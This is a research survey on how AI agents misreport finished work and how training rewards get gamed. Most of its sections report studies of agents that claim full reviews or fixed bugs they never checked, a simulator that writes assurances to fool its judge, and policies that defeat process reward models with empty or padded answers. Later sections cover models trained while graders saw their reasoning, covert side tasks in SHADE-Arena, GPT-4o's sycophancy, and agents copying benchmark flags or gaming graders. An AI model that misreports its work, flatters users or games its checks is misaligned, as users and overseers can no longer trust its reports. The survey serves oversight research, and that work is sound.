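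The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It accepted a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy. It also rejected the removal of a verification step on the grounds that this would only attract unverified signups, but the removal raised the signup count by 7. A real business might well agree with the judge in the second case, since the signup count is only a proxy.

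Park and Choi then ran a control task in which the judge could check the goal by reading the page, which needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge no longer accepted any unhelpful changes, though half of the changes accepted based on the agent's own report were still unhelpful. The same judge had done badly when it had to predict how users would react.

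This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but poor evidence for its size, because the pilot used one agent model and three runs per evaluator, and different simulator settings would give different error rates. Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress, which in their draft plan covered only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. In the main task, every unhelpful change that the first two evaluators accepted had reduced signups, so all three evaluators would have scored zero under the original definition. Counting losses as well is sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the change, but the plan was less firm than a proper preregistration.

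### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Some tasks have no signup count or test suite to check an agent's report against. If a user asks for a security review of a hundred files, a list of three problems might come from a thorough review or from opening only ten files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares what agents said about their reviews with what they had opened. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each has between 100 and 519 documents in scope, all of which fit in the context windows of the proprietary models.

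Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools. A program then searched the output of every tool call, including those of subagents, and counted a file as touched if it found at least one line that occurs only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

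In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups as misleading, which is 80.4% of the runs. Their decision to count omissions affects Grok 4.6 most, since it claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 54. The decision seems fair, because the instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

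A language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made the classification from the agent's final message, its saved report and the program's list of touched and untouched files. It did not see the transcript. Like the judges in Advani's study, it saw only text, but its job was narrower because the program establishes what happened and the judge decides only what the report claims about it. If the judge misread some reports, the 80.4% figure would be wrong, but the 67.9% figure would not be affected.

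Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Runs in which the agent falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The main cause was probably the failure to read the files, rather than the false claim itself, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs with an admitted gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users had a warning. Even when the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of runs.

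These rates come from review scenarios that Smyth and colleagues designed to require thorough reading, after simpler collections had failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They developed the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions of developers' ordinary work with coding agents. They compared each claim with the commands and outputs that came before it, and found that 162 reports (37.2%) had at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The developers had all opted into logging and worked in public repositories, so the figure may not apply to company code.

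Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request used. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version, which was still running. The tests and the health check verified something other than what the agents claimed.

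The studies so far use different denominators, so their headline rates are not comparable.

| Study | What counts as a wrong report | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Agent claims completion but the final state is wrong | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent writes "success" but the tests fail | 1,879 failed runs with a status | 76% |
| Park and Choi | Agent claims an improvement but signups do not rise | 54 cycles | 56% |
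| Smyth and colleagues | Agent claims or implies a complete review | 774 incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37% |

The first, second and fourth rows cover only runs in which something had already gone wrong. Over all 1,140 runs of OverclaimBench, for instance, the rate of misleading reports is 55%. A report's reader usually doesn't know whether the run failed, so the rate over all runs is more useful to them.

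Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and check each against the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, without the claim-by-claim check, it caught 60%. Advani's judges also had transcripts but did far worse. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of those judges, which probably explains much of the difference. The questions also differed. A judge can often check a claim such as "the linter found no errors" against one line of output, but to answer "was the task completed?" it has to work out everything the task involved.

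### Writing for the judge

All these reports came from finished models, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes first-hand how a model learned to exploit its judge during training. The model simulates environments by predicting what a terminal, website or app would return after an agent's action. A judge rated the predictions from 1 to 5 on five criteria. During reinforcement learning, the simulator began inserting assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

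The developers took three countermeasures. They assigned a tenth of the reward's weight to a program that checks for correct output. For content with only one right answer, they told the judge to require an exact match, so that praise earned no reward. They also showed the judge only the predicted output, not the model's reasoning.

These assurances appeared in simulated tool output, which a careful judge trusts more than the agent's own prose. An agent trained in such a simulator could read that an operation succeeded when a real system would have returned an error. Its report of success would then match the transcript but be wrong.

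### What a summary leaves out

In long tasks, even the agent may no longer have the full record, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes the usual solution, compaction, in which a language model summarises the history when it approaches the limit, and the summary replaces the original. The agent then treats the summary as the history. Several widely used agent frameworks compact by default. According to *Slipstream* (2026), they often do so well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their context grows.

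Suppose a lead agent asks a subagent to fix the overlapping-keys bug described at the start of this report. The subagent rewrites the function responsible but cannot install the software that runs the tests.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Subagent's log | Rewrote merge function. Test runner failed to install. Tests not run. |
| Subagent's report | Rewrote the merge function to handle overlapping keys. Tests not run. |
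| Lead agent's context after compaction | Overlapping keys: merge function rewritten. Next: update changelog. |
| Lead agent's final message | Fixed the overlapping-keys bug and updated the changelog. |
| Dashboard | Resolved |

The first three entries are true. "Fixed" is the first word without support, and by then nothing in the lead agent's context would contradict it. The failed attempt to install a test runner is easy to lose at the compaction step because it looks a lot like exploration. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes compaction as keeping constraints, open decisions and the state of completed tasks while discarding the exploration that led to them.

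A judge who reads only the compacted text cannot recover the missing fact. *KVMem* (2026) puts the general point in symbols. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. Because a summary is shorter than its source, there can be two different histories with

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Let $H_1$ be a run in which the tests passed and $H_2$ the run above, in which nobody ran them. If both lead to "merge function rewritten", a judge has the same input in both cases and no basis for treating them differently. Suppose the tests passed in a share $p$ of all the runs behind that summary. If the judge has to say for each run whether they passed, its lowest possible error rate is

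$$\min(p,\, 1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$, the judge's best strategy is to answer yes every time, which is wrong in 30% of cases. A more capable judge, or one that reasons for longer, would do no better. Someone who knew $p$ could correct the average over many runs but would still not know which runs to leave out of a training set. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had the same limitation, which is why its $\Delta$ was zero.

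*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the summariser has to select what to keep before anyone has asked a question, so it may omit details about the tests that someone later needs. Each further round of compaction works only from the previous round's output, so it can lose more information but cannot recover what is already gone.

How much this matters depends on what survives outside the summary. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the history to be summarised grew longer during a run in every type of task, but at later compactions agents did worse on search tasks and better on coding tasks. The paper suggests that this is partly because a coding agent's changes are still in the files after compaction, whereas much of what a search agent has found exists only in the history. The rewritten function in the example is also still there, so a verifier can run the tests and see whether they pass.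 But no later test can establish whether a reviewer read a file, so checking that requires keeping the log.

### Relayed claims and shortened transcripts

A lead agent that collects reports from subagents is in much the same position as a judge with a summary. Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Delegation improved the reviews, raising the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

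That increase can be misleading, because there were far fewer incomplete reviews. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 runs. A user would be better off with delegation, but when a review did have a gap, the lead agent was even less likely to mention it. This may be because the lead agent doesn't know exactly which files its subagents opened. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

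Lead agents may also trust subagents more than they should. In the attack experiments of *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), two Claude models rejected a fabricated claim when it came from a fellow agent but adopted it when their own subagent returned it. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten announcements of successful fixes in a working multi-agent system, and four failed the recheck. Ten claims from one system are too few to estimate a general rate, but the paper points to a real risk that an agent reading such an announcement could drop its own precautions.

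Judges, too, often receive a shortened version of the run. The system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) shortens each run to fit a fixed length limit by repeatedly cutting the longest remaining outputs, starting with the kinds of steps it ranks as least important. Because it uses fixed rules instead of a language model, it cannot add a false claim of success, but it could still cut the one line of a long test log that reports a failure. Even a judge with tools may depend on summaries. In the search tasks of AJ-Bench, web pages were often so long that Shi and colleagues had a model condense them before the judge read them.

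The instructions to the summariser also matter. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) tells its summariser to describe the agent's actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. By contrast, in one experiment in *What and When to Distill* (2026), a model reads a run and writes a short assessment whose first sentence must state whether the run succeeded. This assessment then guides the training of another model. If the summariser has no verified result to copy, it has to guess whether the run succeeded and state the guess as a verdict.

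Measurements of how often automatic summaries overstate a run are much harder to find than similar measurements for agents' final reports. The argument from $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$ proves that a summary can hide a missing test, but not how often this happens. A team could measure this directly without much difficulty by taking runs in which it knows whether the tests ran, compacting them with its usual settings, and counting how many summaries still state whether the tests ran.

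### What self-reports are good for

Agents' reports are worth keeping because they take almost no effort to collect and are sometimes the only evidence available. Yang and colleagues, for example, could not restore the original environments of the sessions they studied, so they had to work from transcripts. An agent's account of what it did not do is especially useful. In OverclaimBench, the reviews in which the agent admitted a gap missed the most defects, so they were the right ones for a user to send back for more work.

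The wording of a report can also help people decide which runs to check. Advani trained a simple classifier on word patterns in the closing messages. The 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half of those runs were false alarms, which is acceptable for a list that a person will review but not for an automatic verdict. The classifier worked much less well when trained on airline tasks and used on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style made the classifier miss them in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, so it would make a poor reward.

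Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from the task. An evaluation could pair the same work with three reports, one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting. The hedged report is included because penalizing only false claims would teach agents to say as little as possible. Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

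Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI responded to false claims by its model o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. This figure does not show whether such training helped, because there is no version of the same models without it for comparison. Training on impossible tasks may also teach an agent something different from training on long, tedious tasks that it could have finished.

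## Partial progress and unintended inputs in the reward

An agent's false report can enter a reward by accident, but developers also add weak evidence to rewards on purpose, because a model learns very little about hard tasks from a reward given only for completing them. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that solves a task with probability $p$ fails all $G$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives this probability as 66% when $p$ is 5% and 92% when $p$ is 1%. Rewarding partial progress distinguishes near misses from attempts that achieved nothing, but it also lets a model earn reward without finishing the task.

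### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails ten tests. The developer gives the agent +1 whenever a test goes from failing to passing, and subtracts nothing when a test goes from passing to failing. Repairing the whole program earns 10. But the agent can also make one test pass, undo the fix and reapply it, earning +1 each time the test starts passing. After 50 rounds it has earned 50 while nine tests still fail, and it can keep earning this way until the run ends.

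Rewarding each test only once removes the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour training favours. For example, an agent might fix ten tests one after another with changes that each break the previous test. It would collect all ten bonuses, although no two tests ever pass together. Rewarding the agent at every step for each test that currently passes has a different fault, because the agent can earn more by prolonging the run.

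| What the agent does | +1 for every fix | +1 for the first fix of each test | Change in the number of passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes all ten tests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixes one test 50 times, breaking it in between | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixes all ten in turn, but each fix breaks the previous one | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The classic real case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

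Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. An agent receives −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one back then give a total of (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this pair often enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the pair gives −2 and the agent has no reason to repeat it.

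### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state of the environment, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

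Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In the repair task, if $\Phi$ is the number of passing tests and $\gamma$ is 1, fixing a test earns +1 and breaking one earns −1, as in the last column of the table.

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

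The sum telescopes. Each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total therefore doesn't depend on the route, and no detour can increase it.

The best policy stays the same if the agent also cannot influence the remaining terms of the sum. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is fixed when the agent begins. In an endless task, the final term vanishes if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to Grześ (2017). *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that in tasks of fixed length, shaping lowers the expected reward of every policy by the same constant, the average starting potential, so the ranking of policies does not change.

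The potential doesn't have to be accurate, and according to Devlin and Kudenko (2012) it may even change during training. In theory, a designer could base the potential on a checklist that the agent ticks itself, because the last step would take back any reward gained from false ticks. A bad potential can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary, since any other bonus that depends on transitions can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

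If the final potential is set to zero, an agent that repairs nine of the ten tests gains 9 along the way and loses 9 at the end, so its total bonus is the same as that of an agent that repaired none. The bonuses can still help an algorithm that credits individual steps, because it learns immediately that fixing a test was a good move. They do nothing for GRPO when it gives each attempt a single total reward. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. To learn from a group of failed attempts, GRPO needs a bonus that breaks the guarantee.

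### Partial credit that changes the objective

Hu and colleagues break it knowingly. They built 1,170 training tasks by first generating correct data, such as the records of a retail warehouse, and then corrupting it in known ways. The agent gets the corrupted files and has to restore them. Because the correct state at every stage is known, a program can score the agent's files after each turn. The resulting potential runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent destroys finished work. A stage earns no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so an agent can't collect points for a late stage built on faulty early ones. The reward for a run is

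$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits its work and a strict verifier accepts it, and 0 otherwise. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25.

In one group of eight attempts at a warehouse task, none passed. One attempt built a complete warehouse but never submitted it, and earned the full 0.25 for partial progress. Because the others earned less, GRPO could reinforce that attempt.

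No single failed run can outscore a pass, but the worse policy can still have the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always stops 90% of the way through a task, which earns 0.225. Another policy takes more risks, passing with probability $p$ and otherwise ruining its files, so it earns $1.25p$ on average. If $p$ is below 18%, the first policy earns more on average, even though it never finishes a task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible.

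Each task also had to give a score of zero to untouched files and to 14 known kinds of cheating, and the progress scorer was not allowed to share code with the verifier. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks solved 28% of the computing and mathematics tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam at least once in five attempts. That is 65% more than before training and level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The gain combines the effects of the new tasks and the progress reward.

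*COBALT* (2026), a method for training coding models to improve a program over several turns, first gave partial credit equal to the share of tests passed. The models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. *COBALT* then switched to a reward with stages and added a bonus for improvement, equal to 0.1 times the difference between the new pass rate and the best earlier one. A program that goes from 50% to 80% earns a bonus of 0.03. Falling back to 50% loses 0.03, and returning to 80% earns nothing, so a model gains nothing by breaking and repairing its own work.

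### Process reward models

In both of these systems a program measures progress. No program can do that for most steps of a mathematical argument, so developers train a model to do it. A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. The labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) notes that the most widely used dataset, PRM800K, needed 800,000 human judgements to cover 12,000 problems. The PRM's scores predict what a human would have decided, so they are proxy signals even when they are usually right.

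Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a PRM on that dataset and then used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that follow each step. With that method, training collapsed at its 25th step, and by its 80th the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

Cheng and colleagues show how this happened in one attempt. The first three steps only planned the solution and received good scores, while several later steps contained errors and received bad ones. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty steps less likely, so the model could raise its reward by planning without ever solving the problem.

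Their remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. Some invented scores illustrate the difference.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
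|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| The same solution with six harmless remarks added | the same, plus six scores of 0.9 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| An opening sentence and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A model rewarded by the sum of its step scores gains by adding easy steps. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, adding steps never helps, but leaving out difficult ones does, and the opening sentence alone scores higher than the correct solution.

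Scoring by the worst step kept training stable for over 200 steps, and the model averaged 49.3%, about as good as the 48.3% it reached when Cheng and colleagues rewarded verified final answers instead. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many steps. But at step 270 the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM rewarded these outputs because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not a solution follows. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually collapsed this way. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

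Cheng and colleagues then gave the model verified answers for a tenth of the problems, alongside the PRM's scores. Training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of this gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged within a point of each other. But with two other base models, the combined method led by two to four points even when AMC23 is excluded, so the verified answers seem to have helped.

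They did not make the reward safe at every weight. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the verifier accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps of the first such response.

### How a policy fools a process reward model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from one of two open PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM detects wrong steps, and the reward was its lowest score for any step. With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached its maximum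 of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no error, so the lowest score was 1.0.

For Skywork's process reward model (PRM), Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from training was due to style. They had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to different AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so style accounts for 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning had become correct.

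The low accuracy is partly due to the choice of problems, since a model this small can hardly solve AIME questions whatever reward it is trained on. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a PRM's score can rise without any improvement in accuracy than that it must. Testing a PRM before use can also mislead. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, they raised the smaller Skywork PRM's score from 0.237 to 0.954, but the same attack lowered the score from Qwen's PRM. A developer relying on that test alone would have picked Qwen's PRM, which ordinary training then defeated completely.

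Rahman and colleagues found similar exploits with PRMs that write out their judgements in words. One of their rewards gave 60% of its weight to the PRM's final verdict and 40% to the share of steps the PRM marked correct. The model began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. If each version has one wrong step, the longer solution's reward is only about 0.01 higher. But GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when all the attempts get the same verdict, tiny differences in the step score produce advantages of the usual size. Another formula divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into one step.

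In the worst exploit, which did not depend on step scores, the model attempted the problem and then appended a different one that it could solve, and the PRM gave the whole response full marks. Accuracy fell close to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. With that rule, a model trained with their best PRM averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on verified answers. PRMs can therefore be useful rewards, although this result used only the PRM's final verdict as the reward. A method that also used the step verdicts to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce did about 3 points better on three of the benchmarks, but it encouraged step inflation unless the researchers penalised extra steps.

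Changing how the PRM learns does not seem to remove the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a PRM trained without human labels with a conventional one. The model trained against the conventional PRM ended up writing empty or nonsensical answers. The model trained against the unsupervised PRM took substantially longer to fail, but eventually it wrote only a single step and stopped.

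### Reward code that saw private reasoning

Developers deliberately add a PRM or a bonus for fixed tests to the reward, but other inputs enter it by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed one such error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought (CoT), in which they work through a task before answering. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive, so Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what the model writes there. If a grader marks down an attempt because the reasoning mentions a shortcut, training may stop the model from taking the shortcut, or it may only stop the model from mentioning it.

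A technical error in some training environments gave reward code access to the model's chain of thought. It affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three sub-domains: computer use through a graphical interface, office-related tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases this code included preference models, which predict human preferences. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

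Reasoning was exposed in 8% of episodes, but it could have changed the reward in far fewer. A program that only checks a spreadsheet cell would give the same reward with or without the reasoning, but a preference model would probably respond to anything in its input. A program that searches the output for the correct answer could find it in the reasoning and accept an attempt whose final answer was wrong.

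Anthropic is uncertain how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without revealing it, the success rate on runs with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may not have caused this rise, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. In another test, which covered only mathematics, the model solved problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the wording. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk that training had made its alignment evaluations misleading, partly because it keeps its main monitors out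 of training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, is more critical in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent it. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

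Redwood speculates that the error happened because many groups build training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It praises Anthropic for disclosing the error and notes that the company's risk assessment does not depend much on reading the CoT. Its broader concern is that similar mistakes would be far more dangerous with more capable models, especially once AI systems do much of the development work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doubts that the accidents are the main reason.

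### Why the score looked normal

An error like this can affect several models before anyone notices, because the training log usually stores only the final reward. Suppose two attempts produce identical spreadsheets, but in one the model's reasoning mentions that it will skip a final check. A preference model that can see the reasoning gives that attempt 0.7 and the other 0.8. Someone reading the log can't tell from these scores whether the reasoning or an ordinary difference in quality caused the gap. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which would also remove any rise or fall shared by the whole group.

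The training curve doesn't reveal the error either, because average reward should rise as a model learns, and the model may really be getting better at its tasks. If its reasoning also becomes cleaner, a monitor that reads the reasoning will flag fewer problems, and the developer may take this as better behaviour. By contrast, a bug that crashes the reward code or gives every attempt zero will attract attention within hours.

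Finding the error requires looking at what the reward code receives. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of its exact input. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 samples shows it is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. The earlier error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the chance of finding it this way is at most 1%. A larger automated test would change only the reasoning in many recorded runs and compute the reward again. Any difference beyond the grader's normal variation would mean that the reasoning affects the reward.

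Redwood Research's post had complimented OpenAI on apparently keeping the CoT out of its rewards. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders had seen the CoT, ran it on past training runs, and found that it had made the same mistake. According to Redwood's review of OpenAI's disclosure, the exposure affected some of the training for recent models. OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that its analyses found no clear loss in how well researchers could monitor the models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

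### User approval as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

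OpenAI had added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal deliberately, with some reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, which is only a proxy for whether the answer was good, since people often like being agreed with.

OpenAI attributes the episode to several changes, though some accounts blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that "in aggregate, these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and describes all this as an early assessment.

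Adding a new signal to the reward can reduce the influence of an old one, even if the old signal itself doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.) Each signal can look useful when developers test it separately, as OpenAI reports each of its changes did.

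A list of everything that entered the reward would have exposed Anthropic's error, but OpenAI already knew that its reward included user ratings. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, the side effect of those ratings. Its general evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which a small group of users had liked the new version. The metrics for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to get.

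## Leaked answers and graders the agent can alter

User ratings are weak evidence of quality. A test run is much stronger evidence, but its result is no longer a verified outcome if the agent can read the answers or alter the grader while it works.

Sometimes the agent can find the answer and copy it. The verdict is then true but, as with a memorised fix, it is not evidence of skill. In other cases the grader runs programs, reads files or accepts numbers that the agent can change, so the verdict may be false. CAISI calls copying answers "solution contamination" and fooling the scoring system "grader gaming". Grader gaming also includes patches, like the disabled assertion, that satisfy the tests without altering them.

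### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations for both problems, and people then checked every apparent success.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the solution or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code it had to fix | o3: 2 |
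| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests with a patch that would clearly not work | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | several tasks, five models |

A Cybench task is a hacking puzzle whose solution is a secret string called a flag. The puzzles come from past competitions, and many competitors have posted their solutions online. CAISI also discovered that agents had found one flag in a configuration file that accidentally contained it. On CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability to affect a server in some way, such as making it unresponsive. On one task, GPT-4o made the server unresponsive by flooding it with data, and it received full credit because the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

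These counts are small, but failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. The number of successes therefore depends on how well the benchmark's designers blocked shortcuts, as well as on how often models look for them.

### Fixes left in the version history

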